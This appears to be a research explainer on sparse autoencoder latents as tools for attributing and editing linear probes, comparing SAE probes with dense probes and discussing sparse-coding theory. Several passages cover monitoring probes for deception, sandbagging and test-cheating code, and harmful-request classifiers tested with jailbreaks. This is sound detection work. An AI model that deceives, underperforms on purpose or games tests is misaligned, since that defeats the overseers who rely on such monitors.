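A researcher usually wants to know which latents matter over a whole dataset. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds when it does. Ranking latents by the size of w·d_i needs no data, but it uses only the decoder direction and so ignores when each latent fires. Suppose one latent has w·d_i = 0.5 but fires on one token in 10,000, at value 2. Its average contribution is 0.0001. Another has w·d_i = 0.05 and fires on half of all tokens, at value 4. Its average contribution is 0.1, a thousand times larger, although it would rank far lower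 by w·d_i.

Average contribution isn't quite the right measure either, since a latent that is equally active in both classes raises or lowers all scores alike. For explaining how a probe tells the classes apart, it makes more sense to use

(average z_i over positives − average z_i over negatives) × (w·d_i)

Summing this difference over all latents and adding the corresponding difference in w·e gives exactly the gap between the two classes' average scores. The difference can still be small for a latent that has a large effect on a few examples.

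### Deleting latents

Once the researcher has a set S of latents to remove, the arithmetic is simple. The new activation is

h′ = h − Σ_{i in S} z_i d_i

and the probe's score drops by the sum of those latents' contributions. This works for both causes of contamination. In the earlier examples, feature 2 alone scored 1.2 because of overlap, and feature 3 alone scored 1.2 because it had accompanied the target in training. Deleting the matching latent brings either score to 0.

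Deleting both latents 2 and 3 leaves a score that responds only to feature 1, which no linear probe in the plane can achieve. This is possible because the encoder is nonlinear and selects which latents are active on each token. The advantage disappears when it selects the wrong ones. At h = (1.3, 1.5), deleting latent 2 reduces the score from 1.30 to 0.11, even if feature 1 was present.

The researcher can retrain the probe on h′ instead of re-scoring with the old weights, so that the weights can adapt to what is left. But if the deletion leaves a trace of the unwanted feature in h′, that trace may still predict the training labels, and the new probe can learn to use it.

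Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) automate the choice of which latents to keep in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They keep the k latents whose average values differ most between the classes, delete the others, add the reconstruction error back, and compute a probe or a difference of means from the result. They then test the new vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations to push its output toward a concept.

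The results on Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. For the concept of coordinating with other AIs, the difference-of-means success rate rose from 38 to 46 percent with 1,000 latents but fell to 36 percent with 5,000. The linear probe's success rate for that concept fell from 24 percent to 12 percent at best. Each concept had only 50 test prompts, so one prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points, and the best k varied by concept.

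Even if the gains were larger, this rule would address only part of the problem. It keeps any latent that differs between the classes, whether the latent is part of the target or only occurs alongside it. It would probably keep feature 3 in the earlier example, since that feature was more common among the positives. Someone who knows what the probe is supposed to detect would have to remove it.

Deleting a whole latent may also damage something the researcher wanted to keep, since many latents still respond to more than one concept. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one concept while it stayed accurate on the others. When they set the relevant units to zero, latents gave better results than the model's own units in only 19 of 40 comparisons. They then tried scaling each unit's value down in proportion to the estimated probability that the target concept produced it,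 and latents did better in 38 of the 40.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested deletion on a probe with a severe and known fault. In their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a person chooses which latents to delete. They trained the probe to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels perfectly, and the labels gave no information about whether the researchers wanted the probe to detect profession or gender.

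The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A good profession probe should be highly accurate on profession there, while its predictions should match gender only 50 percent of the time. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on activations from the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over the tokens of each biography.
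2. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each latent were zero, using SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream throughout the model. This left 67 latents above a threshold.
3. Read the texts on which each of the 67 is most active, along with the next-token predictions that change most when it is deleted. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including one that fires on female-related words in biographies of women.
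4. Set those 55 to zero while the model runs, and apply the probe to the resulting activations. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same biased data.

The estimate in the second step multiplies a gradient by the change in the latent's value. A latent that never fires therefore gets an estimate of zero, however well its decoder direction lines up with the probe.

| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
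|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. The original probe detected gender much better than profession. SHIFT with retraining made it perform almost as well as a probe trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels.

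The other rows help show where the improvement came from. The concept bottleneck replaces each activation with its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities. This removed much of the gender cue, but less than SHIFT did. For the two rows "chosen with test labels", the researchers used gender labels from the balanced set to find the 55 units that contributed most to predicting gender. Neurons chosen this way still did poorly. Latents that a person chose by reading texts did as well overall as latents chosen with the labels, and better on the worst group.

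Later work has extended the result. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran the task on three language models and chose latents with a sparse linear classifier, which needed fewer latents and less computing time for about the same accuracy. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions by deleting latents in Gemma-2-9B. The model could still recognise the demographic associations of names, which is some evidence that deletion can be selective.

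A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the original task was too easy. Deleting only the 10 latents at the embedding layer, which represents each token separately, gave 85.6 percent accuracy, close to the 88.5 percent from deleting all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the training texts and probing an early layer gave 93.7 percent, with 89.2 percent on the worst group. That matches SHIFT with retraining and doesn't require an SAE. The post presents this as a criticism of the dataset and leaves open whether SHIFT would work on harder ones.

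Word deletion requires someone to suspect gender beforehand, whereas SHIFT would have exposed it. SHIFT might also work on contaminating features that no list of words can capture. But a comment in the discussion of *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* calls this last argument "a bit shaky", because it assumes that SHIFT has no reason to fail where word deletion fails. The Bias in Bios result can't support that assumption, since nearly all of the effect there could be obtained from single words.

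The biased labels used in SHIFT don't distinguish gender from profession, so the distinction has to come from the SAE's training text, the texts used to interpret the latents, or the person who reads them. In the forum discussion *Hard DBIC*, which concerns classifiers that behave identically on the available data, one participant suspects that SHIFT works mostly because general text contains examples in which gender and profession don't go together as they do in the biased biographies. Another expects that the biased biographies alone would have been enough to interpret the latents. Marks and colleagues used The Pile, a large general text collection, so their experiment doesn't show which participant is right.

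The answer would matter most for pairs of properties that rarely occur separately in text. The post on token-level features gives the example of a model that does what a person wants and one that does what looks good to that person. If an SAE has a single latent for both, the researcher cannot remove one property without removing the other.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the model's answers

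Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the score split to a probe whose contents nobody knew beforehand. They asked whether the latents that matter to a truth probe also matter to the model's own answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on six topics, such as cities and inventors, along with their negations, and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly.

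The probe, taken from earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, is the direction that best captures whether a statement is true after a regression separates truth from whether the statement contains a negation. On layer 20, where a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents was available, the probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues rejected logistic regression because its top latents changed with the strength of the penalty on large weights, even though its accuracy on the training data stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. The 30 latents with the largest weights under no penalty and the 30 under the strongest penalty had a Jaccard index (shared members divided by all members) of only 0.07. This affects any attempt to list a probe's evidence, because equally accurate probes can produce quite different lists.

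The researchers ranked all latents in two ways: by the size of w·d_i, and by the gradient of the model's answer margin (its output for "True" minus its output for "False") with respect to each latent. The two top-16 lists shared 2 latents, and the top-200 lists shared 22. The overlap was 11 to 14 percent at every list size they reported. This is far more than chance, which would give about 2 shared latents out of 200, but most of the latents on each list are missing from the other.

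They then deleted latents at layer 20 and counted how many answers changed. Deleting the shared latents flipped 13 percent of answers with 16 latents and 27 percent with 54. Deleting an equal number of latents that were only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions had not simply broken it. When the researchers chose latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the order was the same but the gap was narrower. Deleting shared latents flipped 12.2 percent of answers, and deleting probe-only ones flipped 8.5 percent.

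Deleting 96 shared latents flipped 31 percent of the answers, the highest share, but deleting all 126 flipped only 10 percent, because the last ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

Since w·d_i ignores firing, Tiwari and colleagues also made a selection that takes it into account. They gave each latent an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, trained the weights so that the weighted contributions z_i (w·d_i) reproduced the probe's score, and added a penalty to keep most weights small. Only 3 of the 16 top latents from this selection were also among the top 16 by w·d_i. The results for sets of 16 were:

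| Latents deleted | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Top by size of w·d_i | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Top by gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Deleting the top latents by w·d_i moved the probe's score about three times as much as deleting the shared latents did, but flipped half as many answers. This supports the claim that a probe can detect information that the model hardly uses. The smaller number of flipped answers can't be explained by a smaller change to the activation, because deleting the top latents removed more than twice as much of the activation's length.

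The probe direction as a whole does matter to the model's answers, since removing it flipped 18.1 percent of them. The activation-aware selection came close to that with 16 latents, even though it chose them using the probe's score and no information about the model's answers. So the latents that contribute most to the probe's score on real data do affect the answers, and the failure comes from ranking latents by w·d_i. Per unit of shift in the probe's score, the activation-aware selection and the top latents by w·d_i flipped about the same number of answers. Much of the difference between them may simply be that the activation-aware set contributes more to the score.

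The gradient ranking has the same weakness. The gradient with respect to z_i is the gradient with respect to h, multiplied by d_i, so it measures how the answer would respond to a change in the latent, but not how active the latent is. This may be why the top latents by gradient flipped so few answers, and why SHIFT multiplies the gradient by the change in the latent's value.

The role of the shared latents is also less clear than the word "truth" suggests. In a run of 800 statements, deleting them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the deletion pushed the model toward "False" without making it more honest. Part of the imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but the deletion still flipped 12 percent of the "True" answers and only 4 percent of the "False" ones. The share of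 answers that changed also varied by topic, from 24 percent on Spanish translations to none on animal classes.

All of this comes from one main probe, at one layer of one model, with one SAE. The SAE's normalized squared reconstruction error was 0.21, so the analysis left out a sizeable part of the activation. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on tests in Qwen3-8B, 74 percent of its score came from w·e. Deleting the 50 latents that seemed most important changed 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the SAE's rebuilt activations, but only 2.1 percent on the real ones. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how much of a probe's score the SAE preserves before they interpret any of its latents.

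## The case that ordinary probes do as well

No one has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against, so researchers have tested SAEs indirectly, by asking whether they improve probing. Sceptics point out that a probe limited to a few latents usually does no better than a dense probe, meaning one trained on raw activations, when the training data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the test data. If latents isolate real features, the limited probe should do better in these conditions, because it should fit fewer accidental patterns than a dense probe, which has a free weight for each of several thousand dimensions.

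Researchers did not expect SAE latents to beat dense probes when clean data is plentiful, because an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and its latents therefore carry less information than h does. The question was whether having meaningful units would make up for that loss when dense probes are hard to train.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These range from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each text, they took the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where ordinary methods worked best.

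The SAE probes were logistic regressions with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, fitted to the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes. These latents came from Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The baselines were five methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

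Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked whether a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, and called this the "quiver of arrows" comparison:

1. Train the baseline methods and pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data, which are examples set aside for choosing between methods.
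2. Record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Adding SAE probes to the available methods can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.88. A practitioner who chooses by validation AUC picks the SAE probe, and the test AUC is 0.01 lower than with logistic regression.

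With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUC. The harder conditions, which were supposed to favour latents, gave these results:

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain |
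| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test sets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two rows compare the methods directly because validation data with wrong labels, or data that resemble only the training data, are a poor guide to which method to pick.

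The quiver comparison has a weakness at the smallest training sizes. With a handful of examples, most methods get a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAE probes, so the comparison there measures the effect of using SAE probes by default. Having several SAE probes among the candidates also makes it more likely that one scores well on the validation data by chance. But neither problem explains the overall result, since SAE probes also trailed logistic regression in direct comparisons averaged over the datasets.

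The researchers repeated every condition except shifted test data on Llama-3.1-8B and got similar results. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built on newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### A latent that did not recognise French

Meaningful units seemed most likely to help when the test data differed from the training data. For the living-room task, the researchers trained probes on English texts and tested them on French translations. One latent, which fires on mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English and only 0.64 on French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. The latent covers only part of the property the probe was meant to detect, but nothing suggests that it mixes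 in an unrelated property.

The researchers also tested whether SAE probes were failing because they had learned shortcuts from the training data. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded, then dropped the low-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for a task about living rooms and 0.052 for a logical entailment task. It did not help with recognising politicians, which seemed to need more latents.

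These gains were much smaller than the drop from ordinary to shifted test data, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that shortcuts were not the main problem. But the descriptions were unreliable. In the living-room task, the lowest-ranked latent, described as one for laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on French text, at 0.65. Pruning by description is therefore a weak test of whether shortcuts caused the drop.

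### Advantages that disappeared against better baselines

An earlier forum post by the same researchers had reported advantages for SAE probes with scarce or mislabelled data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call the new results "substantially more negative". They explain that on some very noisy datasets, SAE probes had seemed better when they compared the best test scores, but they could not reliably pick the better method from validation scores.

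Another apparent advantage came from pooling, or combining the activations of all the tokens in a text. Anthropic's classifier for prompts about biological weapons used each latent's maximum over the text, while the baseline used each raw coordinate's. A latent's maximum can show that something occurred somewhere in the text. A coordinate of the residual stream has no special role, so its maximum is much less informative, which made the baseline weak.

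Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried an attention probe, which learns one vector q to decide how much each token counts and another vector v to score it:

score = Σ_t α_t (v·h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and the weights α_t are the softmax of the values q·h_t, so they are positive and add up to 1. On 60 of the datasets, pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for last-token SAE probes. When attention probes were added to the baselines, the pooled SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

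SAEs looked most useful for finding faults in datasets, but logistic regression led to the same discovery in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. An SAE latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, because more of the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop and more of the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran the logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation too.

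The other case was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and in those cases the labels were often wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25 percent of the labels. Logistic regression trained on the faulty labels also identified mislabelled sentences.

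On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression baseline. This is probably because a classifier that uses one latent has too few parameters to learn the labels' mistakes. But all three classifiers agreed with the vote about equally often over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences.

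Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs much more convenient for this work, because websites for browsing latents and their descriptions already exist. They also expect the logistic regression method to miss an unwanted feature that is only the second or third most important in a dataset.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task, detecting whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test set, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. They added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply anyway) to some harmful requests and wrapped others in innocuous tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used different sources, jailbreaks and innocuous tasks.

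A linear probe on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The best single SAE latent did not fit the training data. About 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples from the same sources, but they were clearly worse on the OOD data. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and training a new SAE entirely on chat data did no better.

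Part of the gap might come from limiting the probe to a few latents. The researchers therefore also trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activation ĥ. Such a probe can draw on every active latent at once and lacks only the reconstruction error. Compared with a probe on h, it lost the following amounts of AUC:

| SAE | Training data | New data, same sources | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
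| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss on OOD data was 16 to 27 times larger than on new data from the same sources. A researcher who tested only on data from those sources would conclude that the SAE had kept everything the probe needed. The SAE may not have dropped a feature for harmful intent, though, because many directions separate the training data almost perfectly, and a probe trained on ĥ may learn a different one that happens to transfer less well.

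Smith and colleagues discuss several explanations for the weak results with a few latents, and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may depend on many of the model's concepts, in which case a few latents would not be enough even with a perfect SAE. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, and the loss on ĥ is consistent with this. Latents may also represent shortcuts as cleanly as the intended signal, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the signal.

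The baseline scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin, and the study can't show how latents would do on a task where dense probes fail. The SAE also helped the baseline, because the researchers used latents to find several unintended differences in the data and cleaned them up before training either kind of probe. For example, only the harmless set originally contained questions, and one of the latents that best separated the original data seemed to respond to question marks. Even so, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of these results and negative results elsewhere on probing, unlearning and steering.

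### Results from other models and tasks

OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) had more success with SAEs. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, they probed a version of GPT-4o using an SAE with about 512,000 latents. Probes on SAE latents pooled over the text generally beat probes on the last token's raw activation at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. With the most training data, 10 latents were enough for a competitive harassment detector. On film reviews, however, the pooled latents did worse than last-token probes when training data were scarce, probably because the last token already held most of the signal and the other tokens added noise.

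The advantage was less consistent on shifted data, such as non-English text after training on English. In two of four comparisons, SAE probes did worse on shifted data than last-token probes that had matched them on familiar data. A different method generalized better and needed fewer labelled examples. It adds a question to the end of the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and probes the model's activation after the question. This requires extra computation for every text, so Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when compute is too limited for it. They did not compare SAE probes with attention probes, which had removed much of the benefit of pooling in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments.

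Comparisons from 2026 mostly agree with the earlier ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested deception detection in Gemma-2-27B, at a layer about two thirds of the way through. Latents scored the same as raw activations or slightly lower on most datasets, but they improved some scores where pressure related to harm makes deception hard to tell apart from other safety-related signals. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that classifiers of malicious prompts can rely on dataset shortcuts with latents as well as with raw activations.

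*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) examines a more extreme imbalance, with 1 to 10 positive examples and up to 1,750 negative ones. Using all the negatives instead of an equal number of each class raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Comparisons between latents and raw activations rarely show differences as large as these gains from extra data.

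### Whether perfect latents would have won

Sam Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, disputes what these experiments show about SAEs. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks argues that even if an SAE divided activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, sparse probes might not generalize much better than dense ones. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts.

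Some algebra supports Marks. If an SAE has no reconstruction error, any linear probe w on h gives the same score, apart from a constant, as a probe on the latents with weight w·d_i on latent i. The dense probe therefore already uses the latents, whereas the sparse probe can use only k of them. This restriction helps if the property depends on a few features and hurts if it depends on hundreds. The researcher also uses the labels to choose which latents to keep. Even a perfect SAE could have a latent for question marks, and the usual selection rule would have kept it on the original DeepMind data.

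But the equivalence holds in only one direction. A perfect SAE's nonlinear encoder can isolate a feature that no linear probe on h can, as in the three-direction example. Probes on perfect latents should therefore outperform dense probes on new combinations of features when cross-talk causes the dense probes to fail. Near-perfect OOD scores for harmful intent suggest that cross-talk had little effect on that task. Barin-Pacela and colleagues keep the goal of sparse decomposition and look for better ways to achieve it.

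Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage. A DeepMind researcher, replying to Marks, put more weight on the size of the gap, arguing that slightly worse results would have been acceptable but that a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts at all. Either possibility would make the SAE less useful for detecting harmful intent.

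The choice of layer may also have put sparse probes at a disadvantage. A commenter on the *Takeaways* post noted that Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer for all tasks, which they chose because the baselines did best there. If the model doesn't represent a property with a few linear features at that layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, while a probe on 16 latents can't. The commenter suggested trying every method at several layers. One of the authors agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours the baselines but doubted that changing it would matter much.

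Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person decide which latents to keep or exclude, as in SHIFT. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried something close to this without an SAE. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sometimes deceptive, and tested them on other kinds of deception. They used the first 100 principal components of the training activations in place of latents. A language model described each component from the texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and rated how well the component would generalize. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating twice.

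| Test | All dimensions | 19 chosen components | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The numbers are AUCs. Choosing components by their meaning closed 78 percent of the gap to the last column on the first test and 25 percent on the second. The components that the original probe weighted most transferred no better than the full activation. These results support Marks's view that human-readable descriptions can improve a probe, but they come from one model and one training dataset.

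It also gives the sceptics a further argument, because principal components take much less compute than an SAE. A probe on selected components is still a linear probe on h, so a linear probe that transferred well already existed. Logistic regression had found a different one because of the training data. For this kind of contamination, a researcher may not need to undo superposition.

### Predicting a label and explaining the prediction

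All of these comparisons measure how well a probe predicts a label, and a probe can predict well for the wrong reason. In the dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, logistic regression on the last token's activation had an AUC of 0.975, which doesn't show how much the probe relied on the final punctuation. The AUC would stay high on new texts from the same source, so the researcher would have no reason to check whether the probe was relying on punctuation.

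A dense probe gives only a total score, so an SAE could help show which features produced that score even if it never improved a prediction. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues similarly that SAEs may be powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, including spurious correlations in existing predictive models, even if they are weak tools for acting on known ones. The DeepMind team's experience fits this view, since the team was not sure it would ever have noticed the question marks using linear probes without reading the data by hand.

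Marks puts less weight on discovery and thinks the more impressive part of the Bias in Bios experiment was removing gender, once it was known, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Another participant in the discussion doubted that researchers would often lack such data in practice if they spent as much effort on creating it as on interpretability.

Poor predictions from latents still matter for attribution because they can mean that the list of contributions is incomplete. In the Qwen3-8B example from Tiwari and colleagues, a list of active latents would explain only about a quarter of the score. In the DeepMind experiment, the rebuilt activation lost the most accuracy on out-of-distribution data, where a researcher would most want to know what a probe relies on.

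The automatic descriptions of latents can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who used that description to explain a probe's score would attribute the score to the wrong feature.

Labels follow a human definition that may differ from the model's, so a high AUC for a latent does not prove that the attribution is good. A commenter on the DeepMind results imagined a model whose concept of harm differs slightly from the benchmark's. A dense probe would fit the benchmark's definition, and a latent that captured the model's concept exactly would get a lower score. The commenter proposed testing latents on what the model does next, such as whether it refuses a request, so that the labels come from the model's own behavior.

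## The case that sparse coding is right but the learned dictionaries are wrong

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAE latents may perform poorly because SAEs are bad at finding features, even if activations do have a sparse decomposition. They accept Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes do no better than dense ones, but they want researchers to improve the dictionaries in response, since a linear probe can't undo superposition either. Their argument requires that the features be recoverable from the activation in principle, and that SAEs be failing at something another method could do.

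### Recovering features with a known dictionary

Compressed sensing, which gave the width bounds for nonlinear recovery, uses sparsity to choose among the infinitely many lists of numbers that fit a small set of measurements. If most entries are zero and each measurement mixes the entries differently, there may be only one sparse list that fits. Here the list holds the feature values, and the measurements are the coordinates of h. Sparse coding searches for that list, or code, separately for each activation.

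In the three-direction example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could be a2 alone or 0.6 a1 + 0.8 a3. Sparse coding returns a2 because it minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is 1 for a2 and 1.4 for the combination. This is correct if only one feature is ever active at a time, but if features 1 and 3 were both active, it is wrong even though the dictionary is perfect and the reconstruction is exact.

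The same mistake happens every time features 1 and 3 are active together, because replacing 0.6 a1 + 0.8 a3 with one unit of a2 always lowers the sum. For 1.3 a1 + 1.5 a3, the method returns 1.875 a2 + 0.175 a1.

A dictionary has to keep different sparse codes apart to rule this out. The standard condition is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary D satisfies it at order s, with a constant δ below 1, if

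(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s nonzero entries. So D roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. The difference between two codes with at most k nonzero entries each has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the property holds at order 2k, that difference can't vanish, and the two codes must produce different activations. Efficient methods need a smaller δ than this to be sure of finding the right code.

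The three directions satisfy the condition at order 2 with δ = 0.8, so two different single-feature codes never produce the same activation. They fail it at order 3 because 0.6 a1 − a2 + 0.8 a3 = 0, so codes with two active features have no such guarantee.

Checking restricted isometry for a large dictionary is impractical. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different unit-length directions. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) explains that recovery of k active features is guaranteed if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). In the example, μ is 0.8, so the guarantee holds for only one active feature. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and if it has many times more features than that, μ is at least about 1/48. Even with ideally spread directions, the guarantee then holds for only about 24 active features, while the standard SAEs for Gemma 2 models have an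 L0 near 100.

Failing the test doesn't make recovery impossible. Shi and colleagues point out that restricted isometry can guarantee recovery with more active features than coherence can. Random directions usually satisfy restricted isometry if there are enough dimensions, but a researcher would have to check whether a trained network's directions do, and those directions are unknown.

### Finding the dictionary itself

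Without sparsity, activations alone would not determine the dictionary. If a matrix of feature directions A and feature values f produce the activations Af, then for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary AM with values M⁻¹f produces the same activations. Requiring sparse values rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹f usually has many more nonzero entries than f. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results that the data determine the dictionary if the feature values are sufficiently sparse and varied.

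Variety matters because a learner can only separate features that sometimes occur apart. Suppose features 1 and 3 always occur together, in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. Every activation they produce then lies along a2, so a learner will find one feature where the network has two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

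The amount of data matters too. Valentin and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of samples needed when feature values and noise are normally distributed. The bound grows with the square of the number of directions, so doubling the size of the dictionary would quadruple the bound.

Even with suitable data, training may not find the right dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats training as a piecewise biconvex problem. Roughly, within each region of the parameter space, it is easy to optimise the encoder or the decoder while the other stays fixed, but hard to optimise both together. Training can stop at a spurious minimum, where small changes no longer help although a better dictionary exists elsewhere.

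### What a one-pass encoder loses

An SAE also differs from sparse coding in how it computes a code. Its encoder applies one learned rule to every activation in a single pass, whereas FISTA, a common sparse coding algorithm, works on each activation separately and minimises

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

An iterative sparse coding algorithm starts with all values at zero and compares the rebuilt activation with the real one. It then raises the values of directions that point along the remaining error, shrinks every value towards zero, and repeats this 100 times or more. The amortisation gap is how far an encoder's codes fall short of the best sparse codes. The name refers to the way the encoder spreads the computation of optimisation over all inputs by learning one rule in advance.

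The three-direction example has such a gap even if only one feature is active at a time. In a ReLU encoder, latent 2's response to feature 2 (before any bias) is 0.6 times its response to feature 1 plus 0.8 times its response to feature 3, whatever its weights are. If it responds to feature 2, it must also respond to feature 1 or feature 3, and a bias can suppress that false response only up to a certain strength. FISTA avoids this because once a2 accounts for the activation, little error remains for a1 or a3 to reduce. With λ = 0.1, it gives a2 a value of 0.9 for the activation (0.6, 0.8), and it gives a3 a value of 0.7 when feature 3 is active alone at 0.8. A TopK encoder that keeps one latent would also pick the right feature in both cases.

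O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the gap is unavoidable for encoders made of a linear map and a nonlinearity when at least two features can be active and compressed sensing can recover every code. The encoder's outputs before the nonlinearity are linear functions of h, so they can't vary in more dimensions than h has. The researchers also trained encoders with extra layers on GPT-2 activations and got more interpretable latents.

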